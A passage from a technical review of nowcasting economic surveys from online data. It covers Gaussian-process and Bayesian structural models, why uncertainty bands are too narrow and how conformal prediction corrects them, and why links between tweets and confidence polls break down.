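| Matérn 3/2 | 89.4 | 69.8 to 109.0 |
| Linear | 44.5 | 35.1 to 54.0 |
| Sum of the two | 52.9 | 19.5 to 86.3 |

The linear kernel extends the trend of two readings far beyond their range and gives a band of less than 10 points either side, which is hard to justify. The sum gives a similar nowcast but a band more than three times as wide, because it allows for the line to bend. The sum is the most sensible of the three for a signal that might take unprecedented values.

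### Bayesian structural time series for GDP

Many studies of search data use a linear model that already contains a trend. Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2022), in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data*, applied a Bayesian structural time series model to US GDP growth. In its simplest form,

growth = trend + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ + error

trend this quarter = trend last quarter + shock

The inputs xⱼ are monthly economic statistics and Google searches. There are more coefficients than quarters of data, so the prior has to keep most of them near zero. The original version of the model uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which each input has either no effect or a freely estimated one. Kohns and Bhattacharjee also tried the "horseshoe" prior, which shrinks coefficients toward zero by continuously varying amounts and leaves a few large ones nearly unchanged.

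For fixed variances, this model is a Gaussian process too. Its kernel is

k = c + q min(t, t′) + Σⱼ vⱼ xⱼxⱼ′

where c is the prior variance of the trend's starting level, q is the variance of its shocks, t and t′ count quarters from the start, and vⱼ is the prior variance of coefficient j. The middle term does much of the work of the time kernel that the Reddit models lacked. The real difference from the models of Lampos and Hauzenberger is that the online part is a straight line.

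The study used 37 topics and categories from Google Trends, including bankruptcy, mortgages and business news, alongside standard economic series. One of these series was the Michigan index, which was therefore a predictor here rather than the target. The researchers made 37 nowcasts for each quarter, following the publication calendar and using the figures as they stood at the time. They used the first 45 quarters for training. If the data start with Google Trends in 2004, that leaves about 19 test quarters before the pandemic.

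On those quarters, the new versions had errors up to 40% lower than the original structural model. The horseshoe prior beat the new spike-and-slab version by 7% to 25%, and at every nowcast date the horseshoe models were significantly more accurate than an autoregression on four quarters. The first month's searches, available before any official figure for the quarter, lowered the RMSE by 7% to 25% compared with the nowcast on the quarter's first day. Later searches added little to the horseshoe models' point nowcasts and made the original model worse. Ferrara and Simoni likewise found that searches helped nowcast GDP only until official data arrived.

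During the pandemic, search data improved the uncertainty bands more than the nowcasts. The central estimate missed the depth of the 2020 fall with or without search data, but including the data sharply lowered the bottom of the band. Replacing normal errors with a distribution that allows more extreme values produced a band that contained the trough, but it also made the bands very wide in ordinary quarters. Kohns and Bhattacharjee had too few quarters for a meaningful formal test of calibration, so they did not run one. They also did not compare the model with one using a nonlinear kernel, so their gains are evidence for trends and shrinkage, but not for or against nonlinearity.

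### US consumer confidence from weekly searches

The study closest to the Reddit work is a Bank of Finland paper. Heikkinen and Heimonen (2025), in *Online search behavior and consumer intent*, nowcast monthly US consumer confidence from October 2016 to October 2021, with the first year for training. They collected 181 categories of Google searches and arranged them in 16 broad groups, such as travel, health and law. For each month they took the last complete week of searches before the Michigan survey's release, reduced each group to a single number and put that number into a regression:

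confidence = β₀ + β₁ × searches + error

Principal components and partial least squares were both tried as ways to combine the searches into a single number. Partial least squares chooses the weighted sum of searches by how well it moves with confidence, not just by how much it varies. It had the lower error in all 16 groups.

| Search group (partial least squares) | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Law | 6.09 |
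| Business and industrial | 7.16 |
| News | 7.31 |
| Median of the 16 groups | 8.26 |
| Real estate | 10.79 |

The law group covers government, legal matters, the military, public safety and social services. Searches about social services had the strongest association with confidence. The association was negative, perhaps because people look for benefits when they are in financial trouble.

The regression results imply that confidence had a standard deviation of about 10.3 points over the whole period, so the best model's typical error was about 60% of that. But Heikkinen and Heimonen picked it from 32 models by its error on the test data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The test data also include only one pandemic, so a group of searches that happened to jump in spring 2020, when confidence collapsed, would do well even if it didn't help predict confidence in other years.

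The regression contains no past values of confidence, and the study gives no autoregressive benchmark for this target. In Lin and colleagues' work, repeating the last Michigan reading gave an RMSE of 4.20 points over a longer period that also includes the pandemic. This rough comparison suggests that the best search model was less accurate than repeating last month's figure. Models using only search data did no better on private consumption, where even the most accurate models missed the sudden fall of spring 2020.

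The paper does include benchmarks for GDP growth. The table gives RMSEs for a test that begins after the first 12 quarters of data, which start in 2004.

| Country | Last quarter's growth | Consumer confidence | Best search model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.92 | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| Germany | 2.79 | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| Japan | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| United Kingdom | 9.17 | 3.58 | 3.41 |
| United States | 2.62 | 1.66 | 1.57 |

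The search models did far better than the autoregression but only 1% to 5% better than a regression on consumer confidence, and some of them also used confidence or past growth as inputs. The researchers chose each winning model by its test error from up to 480 combinations of search group, method and inputs. Picking the best of so many could easily produce a gain of a few per cent by chance.

The autoregression was also a weak benchmark in this period. After the crash and rebound of 2020, a model that extrapolates from the last quarter will make enormous errors, and one that always predicts roughly average growth will look good by comparison. Heikkinen and Heimonen note that their shrinkage models, which include several of the best-performing ones, predicted only small changes. In a separate comparison for 2009 to 2020, the search models were more accurate in Finland, Japan and the United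 States, and the autoregression was more accurate in Germany and the United Kingdom. However, the published errors for the first three countries are too large to be consistent with those for the full period, so that ranking is doubtful.

### When a flexible function pays

Whether a curve is worth fitting depends on how far the true relation departs from a straight line and on how many readings there are to estimate it. Suppose readings scatter around the true relation with a standard deviation of σ, and the flexible function has the equivalent of p more parameters than the line. Estimating them from n readings adds about σ²p/n to the squared error. If the true curve is typically c points away from the best straight line, fitting it removes c². The flexible function is more accurate when

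c > σ √(p/n)

With σ = 5 points and five extra parameters, the true curve must depart from the line by at least 1.6 points for the extra parameters to help with 48 monthly readings, or by at least 0.7 points with 250 weekly readings. The formula is exact only for ordinary regression. A Gaussian process with well-chosen hyperparameters loses less accuracy when the true relationship is linear, because its prior constrains the fit.

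This helps to explain why flu is a favourable case. Flu has hundreds of weekly readings, and the rate rises severalfold every winter, so the data cover a wide range of conditions and can show a nonlinear relationship. A monthly consumer survey has only 48 readings over four years, and much of the month-to-month movement is sampling error. In the Reddit study of consumer sentiment, replacing a linear model of the text with a Gaussian process lowered the RMSE by 6%, about the same as the gain for flu. On unemployment claims, the linear model with past values outperformed the Gaussian process.

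For a monthly survey, it is therefore sensible to start with past readings, then add the online signal as a straight line, and only then allow a curve. In a Gaussian process, these steps correspond to a kernel over time, a linear kernel on the signal and a smooth kernel on the same signal. If the fitted variance of the smooth kernel is close to zero, the data don't support a curve. A flexible function is most likely to help when the latest survey is several months old or the series is weekly, and least likely when last month's reading is available and the signal stays within its usual range.

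## Why do the bands come out too narrow, and what corrects them?

A Gaussian process's 95% band contains 95% of outcomes if the kernel, the hyperparameters and the description of the survey error are all correct. In practice, modellers estimate the hyperparameters from a few dozen readings, often smooth the data beforehand, and give every survey the same error variance. Each of these choices can make the band too narrow, and each has its own remedy. Modellers can then use the model's past errors to correct some of the remaining error in the band's width.

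### Hyperparameters treated as known

Choosing the most likely hyperparameters, known as maximum likelihood fitting, leaves uncertainty about them out of the band. The fuller Bayesian approach mentioned earlier includes it by averaging over the hyperparameters, θ:

p(new reading | readings) = ∫ p(new reading | readings, θ) p(θ | readings) dθ

*Robust Prediction Interval estimation for Gaussian Processes by Cross-Validation method* (2021) explains that maximum likelihood fitting replaces the distribution p(θ | readings) with a single value, the most likely θ.

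The earlier example, with readings of 96 at month 0 and 88 at month 2, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the length scale could be 0.2, 2.1 or 21 months, with all three equally plausible before the surveys. Their weights after the surveys are then proportional to their marginal likelihoods.

| Length scale | Weight | Estimate for month 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 months | 46% | 90.0 | 10.0 |
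| 2.1 months | 46% | 87.6 | 6.1 |
| 21 months | 8% | 90.2 | 1.9 |
| Average over all three | 100% | 88.9 | 8.0 |

The variance of the averaged prediction is the average of the three variances plus the variance of the three estimates, or 63.3 + 1.5 = 64.8. Maximum likelihood selects 2.1 months by a tiny margin and gives a band of plus or minus 12.0 points, while averaging gives a band of about plus or minus 16.5 points. If the three weights are right, the narrower band has only an 87% probability of containing the indicator.

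Averaging doesn't always widen the band. Without the 0.2-month candidate, the standard deviation would be 5.7, less than the 6.1 from maximum likelihood. With so few readings, the result depends heavily on which values the modeller considers plausible beforehand.

Uncertainty about the overall scale of the variances matters much less. If that scale is the only unknown and the modeller fits it to 48 readings, the correct 95% band uses Student's t distribution and extends 2.01 standard deviations instead of 1.96. Using 1.96 anyway lowers coverage only from 95% to 94.4%. A serious shortfall with a 48-month training window must therefore have another cause, such as a poorly determined length scale or a large number of hyperparameters.

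Averaging has improved bands in experiments on time series. *Marginalised Gaussian Processes with Nested Sampling* (Simpson, 2020) reports substantially better prediction intervals in several forecasting tasks. The method also avoids the risk that a maximum likelihood search can stop at a poor local maximum. In *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (2019), the intervals from averaging contained the later observations in a long extrapolation of atmospheric carbon dioxide, whereas maximum likelihood understated the uncertainty.

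The integral has no exact formula, so a program has to approximate it by drawing many sets of hyperparameters. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) describes the computation required as an obstacle in general and warns that averaging may be counterproductive in straightforward cases. A monthly survey needs very little computation. With 48 readings, 10,000 draws need about 184 million operations, or roughly a second on a laptop.

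### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians have studied how bands behave after maximum likelihood fitting, but under assumptions that only partly resemble a monthly survey.

Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation*, consider a fixed function measured without noise at N points, which fill a fixed interval more and more densely. The modeller fits only the scale, σ, and keeps the length scale fixed. The most likely scale is then

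σ² = (y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m) / N

where K is the kernel matrix for a scale of 1. They prove for Matérn and similar kernels that the ratio of the actual error to the stated standard deviation grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors in some cases. With four times as many points, the band could therefore become at most about twice as overconfident. This is an upper limit, and their numerical tests suggest that the true behaviour is milder. For functions much smoother than the kernel assumes, the band eventually becomes too wide.

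The fitted scale σ gives this protection because it grows when the path is rougher than the kernel assumes. For a Matérn 3/2 kernel over time, their result implies that σ settles at a roughly constant value if the path is as rough as the kernel assumes. If the path is as rough as a random walk, σ grows in proportion to N, which widens the band. With a fixed scale, the overconfidence could be much worse.

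However, survey readings contain noise, and new ones extend the period covered instead of adding points within it. Modellers also fit the length scale and the noise variance, and this theorem does not cover that fitting.

Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, allow for noise and a fitted length scale. They use a slightly modified squared exponential kernel and an idealised regression model with continuous measurements. For a large class of functions with limited smoothness, they prove that the coverage of the set meant to contain the whole function falls to zero as the data accumulate. The length scale fitted by maximum likelihood is too long, so the model smooths away real variation. Widening the set by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n) doesn't help.

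For extremely smooth functions, widening the bands by a constant factor is enough. For a broad class of rougher functions, widening them by a factor proportional to log n provably restores coverage. The proof for averaging over hyperparameters uses the same extra factor, so it does not guarantee that averaging alone is enough. The other remedy multiplies the fitted kernel parameter by log n, which shortens the length scale.

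They then simulated ordinary regression 100 times for each sample size. The table gives the coverage of 95% bands at three points for n = 1,000.

| Method | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at the function's peak | Coverage at x = 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Band widened by log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Length scale shortened | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

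With 100 measurements, the maximum likelihood band had 84% coverage at x = 0.25 and 1% at the peak. More data made the band less reliable at x = 0.25. An overly smooth kernel does the most damage at peaks and troughs, which are often the dates that most interest users of a sentiment index.

Multiplying the bands' width by log n would be impractical for a survey. With 48 readings, log n is 3.9, so a band of plus or minus 8 points would become plus or minus 31. A rougher kernel is a better choice. In Hadji and Szábo's charts, bands from a Matérn kernel contained the true function more reliably, although they did not calculate those bands' coverage because the computation took too long. The Reddit studies used a Matérn kernel, so this theorem doesn't explain why their bands were too narrow.

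### Overlapping averages treated as separate data

The worst bands in the Reddit studies came from models trained on daily values of a 28-day average. The training window held 730 of these values, but most reused interviews already counted in earlier values.

Suppose each day's survey error is independent. Two 28-day averages that end k days apart share 28 − k days, so their errors have a correlation of 1 − k/28. For the purpose of estimating an overall mean, the number of independent averages that would contain the same information is

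n_eff = 730 / [1 + 2(27/28 + 26/28 + … + 1/28)] = 730/28 ≈ 26

A model that treats the 730 errors as independent underestimates the standard error of the mean by a factor of √28, or about 5.3.

The standard Gaussian process model assumes independent errors, so overlap between the averages biases its estimate of the noise variance in particular. If each average has a noise variance of 2.9, survey error contributes a variance of only 2 × 2.9/28, or 0.21, to the difference between successive daily values. Independent errors would contribute 5.8. A fit that relies on day-to-day changes will therefore estimate the noise variance at about 0.1 instead of 2.9.

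Overlap also exaggerates the evidence about the hyperparameters. As a rough illustration, suppose 26 separate averages together favour one length scale over another by 2 to 1. If each average entered the likelihood 28 times, the odds would become 2²⁸ to 1, or about 270 million to 1. Nearly all the weight would then fall on one value, so averaging over hyperparameters would make almost no difference.

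Missing survey noise can explain only part of the problem in the Reddit data. For 28-day averages at a prediction step of 28 days, the mean squared error was 30.5 and the predicted variance was 4.4, a gap of 26. Raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 2.9 would close about a tenth of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between Reddit and the public mood that last for weeks. Such a difference affects dozens of neighbouring values, and a model with only online features treats each one as independent evidence of the link between the two.

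The simplest remedy is to keep every 28th value. This leaves only 26 readings for fitting hyperparameters, which is few, but they reflect the amount of information much more accurately. A modeller can instead use the unaveraged daily values, each with a standard error of about 9 points, and smooth them with the kernel. A third option is to keep the overlapping averages and replace the noise term τ²I with a matrix whose entries are τ²(1 − k/28) for averages k days apart, and zero from 28 days onwards. The kernel must then also be averaged over every pair of days in the two windows. None of these remedies corrects for lasting differences between posts and sentiment, which need an additional kernel over time.

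Filled-in readings similarly make the dataset look larger than it is. Drawing the missing values at random corrects the band only if the model is right. In *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, Frazier and Wang (2026) prove that intervals based on a model's own simulated future data can have coverage arbitrarily close to zero if the model leaves out relevant features of the real data.

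### One noise variance for every survey

Surveys differ in size, but the standard model fits a single noise variance to all of them. Suppose the estimate before a new survey has a variance of 37.2, as at month 3 in the worked example, and the model assumes a noise variance of 4. After the survey, the stated standard deviation is 1.9 points.

| Survey | True noise variance | True standard deviation of the estimate | Coverage of the stated 95% band |
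|---|---|---|---|
| 500 interviews | 2.9 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 125 interviews | 11.6 | 3.1 | 77% |

The model trusts the small survey too much, so its estimate is less accurate than it could be and the band is also too narrow. The remedy is to enter each reading's published sampling variance, sᵢ², directly:

K + τ²I becomes K + diag(s₁², …, sₙ²) + τ²I

Here diag(…) is a matrix with the sampling variances on its diagonal. The fitted τ² now covers only the remaining errors, such as those from question wording. Including the known sampling variances also prevents the total noise variance from being fitted near zero, which would treat sampling error as real movement.

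For a proportion, the sampling variance depends on the proportion itself. If 10,000 people answer independently, the standard error of an unemployment rate is 0.20 percentage points when the rate is 4% and 0.27 when it is 8%. A constant variance fitted in good years is therefore too small in a recession. A binomial model avoids this by using the number of people counted, y, out of a sample of n:

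y ~ Binomial(n, π), with π = e^η / (1 + e^η)

The Gaussian process describes η, which can take any value, while π always lies between 0 and 1. The model automatically gives more weight to larger samples.

Silverman, Hupert and Washburne (2020), in *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2*, used such a model for weekly visits to about 2,600 US healthcare providers. They first removed the share of flu-like illness due to influenza, then fitted the model to data from before late July 2019 and predicted the usual level for March 2020. In the fourth week of March, the excess over that level in New York State was 10.2% of all visits (95% interval 8.0% to 11.2%). Their model lets η vary randomly around the Gaussian process, which allows for more variation than binomial sampling alone.

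A much simpler calculation from past seasonal means and variances gave nearly identical results, probably because the counts were large. It is also easy to make mistakes on the transformed scale. Silverman and colleagues set the prior mean of η at −2.197 and describe this as a prevalence of 0.1%, but it corresponds to 10%.

The binomial formula assumes independent answers, whereas many surveys sample clusters of households and weight the responses. The modeller can allow for this by replacing n with the sample size that would produce the published standard error under the formula. For a rate of 4% with a published standard error of 0.12 percentage points, that is 0.04 × 0.96/0.0012², or about 26,700. The binomial model's posterior also has no exact formula, so the modeller has to simulate or approximate it.

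### Noise that changes or carries over

Published variances don't include errors that change for other reasons, such as falling response. Potter and colleagues estimate a changing noise variance from the model's residuals, the differences between the readings and the fitted function. Their method fits the function with the current noise variances, smooths the logarithms of the squared residuals to get new variances, and repeats. Smoothing logarithms keeps the variances positive. The method adds 1.27 to the smoothed values because the logarithm of a squared normal error is, on average, that far below the logarithm of its variance. Many earlier methods need several measurements at the same input, which a monthly survey cannot provide.

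The approach works best with large data sets, for which Potter and colleagues designed it. The logarithm of a single squared normal error has a standard deviation of 2.2, so the average of 12 monthly values still has a standard deviation of about 0.64, and the estimated variance would typically be wrong by a factor of nearly two. For a survey with a few dozen readings, it is safer to allow one or two changes of variance at known dates, such as a switch from telephone to web.

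Successive surveys can also share errors, because many labour force surveys interview the same households more than once. Suppose two readings each have a noise variance of 4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Quantity | Noise variance if errors are independent | Actual noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two readings | 2 | 3 |
| Change between them | 8 | 4 |

Ignoring the correlation between the two errors makes the bands too narrow for the level and too wide for the change. Putting the errors' covariance, here 0.5 × 4 = 2, in the off-diagonal entries of the noise matrix corrects both. Statistical agencies can calculate these covariances from the overlap in their samples, but outsiders may have to estimate them.

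A lasting bias is an extreme case, in which the errors have a correlation close to 1. A modeller can represent the bias as a second slowly changing function with its own kernel, but the readings measure only the sum of the indicator and the bias. The modeller therefore needs another source of data, such as payroll records, to determine the size of the bias. The Dutch unemployment model described earlier has the same limitation, since the bias of one sample has to be set in advance.

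### Setting the width from past misses

Conformal prediction sets the width of the band from the model's past errors instead of its assumptions. Suppose a modeller has made 24 monthly nowcasts and has the survey reading for each. The modeller divides the absolute error of each nowcast by the model's predicted standard deviation for that month. The resulting score is the number of predicted standard deviations the band had to extend on either side of the nowcast to include the survey reading.

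For a band with coverage of at least 1 − α, the modeller sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

For a 95% band and 24 scores, 0.95 × 25 is 23.75, which rounds up to k = 24, so the modeller uses the largest score. If that score is 2.8, the next band extends 2.8 stated standard deviations either side of the nowcast, instead of 1.96.

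This reasoning doesn't require a normal distribution or a correct kernel. If the next score is equally likely to have any rank among the 25, it has a 1/25 chance of being the largest, so the band has a 96% chance of containing the next reading. With fewer than 19 scores, the required rank doesn't exist, and a 95% band would have to be infinitely wide.

For the monthly Reddit nowcasts, the RMSE was 1.38 times the stated standard deviation. With normal errors and a long enough record, the multiplier on the stated standard deviation would settle near 2.7, and the average band would widen from ±8.1 points to ±11.2.

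The 96% is an average over all the histories that might have occurred, but a user has only one. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026), which applies a conformal method to the risk of engineering failures, points out this limitation. For a model that was already calibrated with normal errors, the largest of 24 scores would lie between about 1.6 and 3.1 in nine histories out of ten, giving the new band an actual coverage between 88% and 99.8%.

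Conformal prediction also calibrates the band for survey readings, not for the indicator itself, so if the survey is biased, the band will reliably contain the biased readings. The method multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same number. It therefore cannot fix bands that are narrow at the wrong times, as the consumer sentiment bands were in the second Reddit study. It is better to correct the noise and the hyperparameters first.

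### Leaving out one reading at a time

The procedure above needs a record of past nowcasts, which uses up scarce readings. Several versions of conformal prediction do not require setting any readings aside. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (Pion and Vazquez, 2024) compares the main ones.

Full conformal prediction tries every possible value for the next reading. It adds each candidate to the data, scores every reading, and keeps the candidate if its score is not among the most extreme. This normally requires a new fit for every candidate, but a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters has formulas that make the calculation quick.

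The jackknife leaves out each reading in turn, predicts it from the others, and uses the resulting scores. In the worked example, predicting month 2 from the reading of 96 alone gives 92.9, with a standard deviation of 8.9. The actual reading was 88, so the score is 0.56. The basic jackknife has no strong guarantee, because predictions can change a lot when one reading is missing.

The jackknife+ method allows for this instability by also using the predictions for the new date from the models with one reading missing. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, adapted it to Gaussian processes. Let m₋ᵢ and s₋ᵢ be the mean and standard deviation without reading i, and let x be the new input. In the simplest version,

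Rᵢ = |yᵢ − m₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| / s₋ᵢ(xᵢ)

upper values: m₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ s₋ᵢ(x)

lower values: m₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ s₋ᵢ(x)

The top of the 95% band is the upper value with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, and the bottom is the lower value with rank 0.05(n + 1), rounded down. The band is wider where the model is less certain because the formula includes s₋ᵢ(x).

Jaber and colleagues prove coverage of at least 1 − 2α, so a nominal 95% band is guaranteed only 90% coverage. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) reports that observed coverage is usually close to the stated level. A more cautious version, which uses the highest and lowest of the leave-one-out predictions, guarantees 1 − α but gives wider bands.

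For a survey, leave-one-out scores have the same weakness as random cross-validation, because most of them test how well the model fills gaps between known values. Dividing by the model's standard deviation corrects for this only if that standard deviation accurately reflects how much harder nowcasting is. Scores from past nowcasts are therefore more relevant when there are enough of them.

### How well the corrections worked

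In the 2024 comparison, Pion and Vazquez fitted Gaussian processes of three different smoothnesses to six mathematical test functions with two to six inputs. They used 20 points per input for fitting and 1,100 others for testing, and repeated this 40 times. They measured calibration by the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over all levels. Jackknife+ reduced the gap in 16 of the 18 cases, left it the same in one and slightly increased it in the other.

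The correction narrowed some bands and widened others. For the Park function with the roughest kernel, the gap fell from 0.25 to 0.04 while the average 90% band became 53% narrower, because the original bands had been much too wide. For the Goldstein–Price function with the smoothest kernel, the gap fell from 0.11 to 0.08 and the average band became 55% wider.

In December 2025, Pion and Vazquez introduced two methods that give a whole predictive distribution instead of a band at one coverage level. The conformal predictive system ranks each possible outcome against the leave-one-out scores, so its cumulative distribution rises in steps. The other method keeps the Gaussian process's estimate but replaces the normal distribution with one whose width and tails are adjustable. It fits the width and tails to the leave-one-out errors, then errs on the side of caution by choosing a width near the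 upper end of the range consistent with those errors. A smaller tolerance makes this choice more cautious.

The table gives the coverage of 95% bands on six test functions, averaged over 100 repetitions with 4,000 test points each. The two conformal methods had the same coverage to the nearest percentage point.

| Test function | Plain Gaussian process | Jackknife+ and predictive system | Adjustable tails, tolerance 0.1 | Adjustable tails, tolerance 0.01 |
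|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 88% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Ackley | 93% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Hartmann, 3 inputs | 95% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Dixon–Price | 92% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Rosenbrock | 91% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Branin | 100% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

All the corrections brought coverage closer to 95% on the functions where the plain model was furthest off. The width figures are harder to interpret. On the Branin function, the adjustable-tails band with tolerance 0.1 was on average 1.91 times as wide as the plain band but had lower coverage. Both bands have the same centre, so a few extremely wide bands must dominate the average. Jackknife+ reached 95% coverage on the same function with a band 42% narrower than the plain one.

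The conformal methods fell slightly short of 95% coverage on most functions. Their guarantees assume that the hyperparameters don't come from the data used for the scores, but the experiment used the same points for both. Pion and Vazquez tested the effect on a difficult function with six inputs. Choosing the hyperparameters from separate data gave the right average coverage, whereas reusing the data gave too little when there were few points. The difference almost disappeared beyond about 120 points.

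Splitting the data avoids the reuse but makes the estimates worse. With 30 points, using half for the hyperparameters and half for the predictions raised the RMSE from 0.39 to 1.11. The predictive system can also fail to produce a finite 95% band. By its formula, this happens in 45% of cases with 30 readings and stops only once there are 39. A modeller with 48 monthly readings is only just above that limit, so reusing the data and accepting an approximate guarantee is more practical.

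These experiments all used exact measurements at randomly scattered points. They are good evidence that the corrections can repair a wrong kernel, but they did not test noisy surveys or the end of a time series.

### When the past is a poor guide

Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, which means that reordering the data would not change their joint probability, so any past reading could equally well have been the new one. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable, but a drifting time series is not, because its order matters.

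Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points over a long run of calm years. A 95% band set from those errors is plus or minus 5.9 points. If the standard deviation rises to 6 in a recession, the same band will contain only 67% of readings. Using only recent errors helps the band adjust, but leaves fewer errors from which to set it.

Adaptive methods give up the guarantee for each month and control the long-run share of misses instead. In one simple version, the band extends c stated standard deviations either side of the nowcast, and c changes after every survey:

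after a miss: c rises by 0.95η

after a hit: c falls by 0.05η

The step size, η, determines how fast the band reacts. Over T surveys, these changes add up to

share of misses − 0.05 = (final c − initial c) / (ηT)

If c stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the share of misses approaches 5% however the series drifts. The formula requires only that the size of the misses, measured in stated standard deviations, has an upper limit, so it holds even if the data are not exchangeable or the model is wrong.

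With η = 0.5 and c starting at 1.96, a miss raises c by 0.475, and it takes 19 hits to undo the increase. If c never exceeds 6, the share of misses can exceed 5% by at most 34 percentage points over two years, and by at most 5 points over 162 monthly surveys, or more than 13 years. The actual share will usually be much closer to 5%, but misses may still cluster at the start of a recession, because the band widens only after a survey result has fallen outside it.

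## Why do links between online data and surveys break down?

A nowcasting model relies on the link between an online signal and a survey staying as it was in the training window. The link can change when people use a platform differently, the platform changes its software, or the survey changes its method. Sometimes there was never a link, because two slow-moving series can be highly correlated by chance. That correlation then disappears as new data arrive.

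### Tweets about jobs and consumer confidence

*From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) compared Twitter messages from 2008 and 2009 with surveys of US consumer confidence. The researchers kept only the tweets containing the word "jobs" from a set of about a billion. For each day, they divided the number of tweets with at least one positive word by the number with at least one negative word, then averaged this ratio over the previous 30 days. This average had a correlation of up to 0.79 with a daily confidence index from the polling company Gallup. Its correlation with the monthly Michigan index was 0.64 when they compared each survey with tweets from 50 days earlier.

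The same study also gave reasons to doubt the link. With 15-day averages and no lag, tweets containing "jobs" had a correlation of 0.73 with the Gallup index, but the correlation was 0.10 for "job" and 0.07 for "economy". In forecasts a month ahead, tweets did slightly worse (a correlation of 0.78) than the Gallup index's own past values (0.80), and using both raised the correlation only to 0.81. Twitter's message volume also grew 50-fold over the two years, so most people tweeting in late 2009 had probably not been tweeting in early 2008.

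Nearly a decade later, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, investigated why the match had faded after 2011. Using the original settings on a different collection of "jobs" tweets, they found a correlation of 0.65 for 2008 and 2009, so the first result was reproducible. They then calculated the correlation for each year up to mid-2014. The table also shows their results with two newer sentiment scorers, VADER and TextBlob. Its last column uses another word list to compare the tweets with a single Michigan question about business conditions in the country.

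| Year | Original method | VADER | TextBlob | Business conditions question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.21 | −0.18 | −0.45 | 0.18 |
| 2009 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 2010 | −0.03 | 0.21 | −0.44 | 0.24 |
| 2011 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 2013 | 0.28 | −0.10 | −0.21 | 0.07 |
| 2014 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The original method's correlation was already close to zero in 2010, recovered in 2011 and vanished again in 2012. A gradual change in how people used Twitter should have produced a gradual decline instead.

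### Small choices, large differences

Conrad and colleagues then sorted the tweets by content and tried three formulas for the daily score, using the number of positive tweets (P) and negative tweets (N).

| Tweets, 2008–2009 | P / N | (P − N) / all tweets | P / (P + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "jobs" tweets | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| News and politics | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Personal | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
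| Job advertisements | 0.71 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated to employment | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The first and last formulas rank any two days in the same order, because P/(P + N) rises whenever P/N does. They differ only in how much weight they give extreme days. O'Connor and colleagues' unsmoothed ratio reached 10 on some days, so part of the original correlation came from a few spikes.

The results by tweet content are even harder to reconcile with a real link. Tweets about news and politics should have tracked consumer confidence best, but job advertisements did much better under the original formula. So did tweets that had nothing to do with employment, such as those about Steve Jobs. Advertisements might reflect the number of vacancies, but if so, their correlation with confidence should not have turned negative under another reasonable formula.

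The choice of lag raised similar doubts. Conrad and colleagues varied the averaging period from 1 to 100 days and the lag by up to 100 days in either direction. The correlation was highest with long averaging periods and when tweets led the survey by about 100 days. They knew of no reason why Twitter users should be months ahead of everyone else. Long averaging periods also inflate correlations between unrelated series.

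They also counted how often the tweets and the index moved in the same direction, which long trends barely affect. The directions matched on 47% of days and in 52% of weeks, about what chance would give. However, these tests were very unlikely to find a link, even if one existed. A single day of the Michigan survey has a standard error of about 9 points, far more than the indicator moves in a day. If monthly readings typically change by 3.7 points, as they did from 2010 to 2017, even a signal that followed the indicator exactly would match the survey's direction on only about 51% of days, 58% of weeks and 77% of months.

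The monthly test was more informative. The tweets matched the index's direction in 16 of 23 months, and random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. But when the researchers started each month on the second day instead of the first, the number of matching months fell to 14, and the number for tweets unrelated to employment rose to 16.

Conrad and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that the match was more than chance. Their tests show that the correlation of 0.65 was very weak evidence of a link, but they don't rule out a modest one. In the table by year, the correlation with the business conditions question is positive in all seven years, averaging 0.38. But job advertisements correlate with the full index at an average of 0.31 over the same years, and TextBlob's average is zero, so the pattern could easily be another accident of method.

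### Testing a signal against unrelated words

One can judge such a correlation directly by checking how often irrelevant data produce one as large. In *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) did this for presidential approval. They considered it a favourable case because political tweets usually make the writer's opinion clear. They collected 1,000 tweets a day containing "Trump" from January 2017 to August 2019, scored their sentiment with VADER, and tried every averaging period up to 45 days with every lag up to 30 days in either direction. The highest correlation with approval polls among these 2,745 combinations was 0.516, which came from the longest average and the largest lag allowed, with the tweets trailing the polls.

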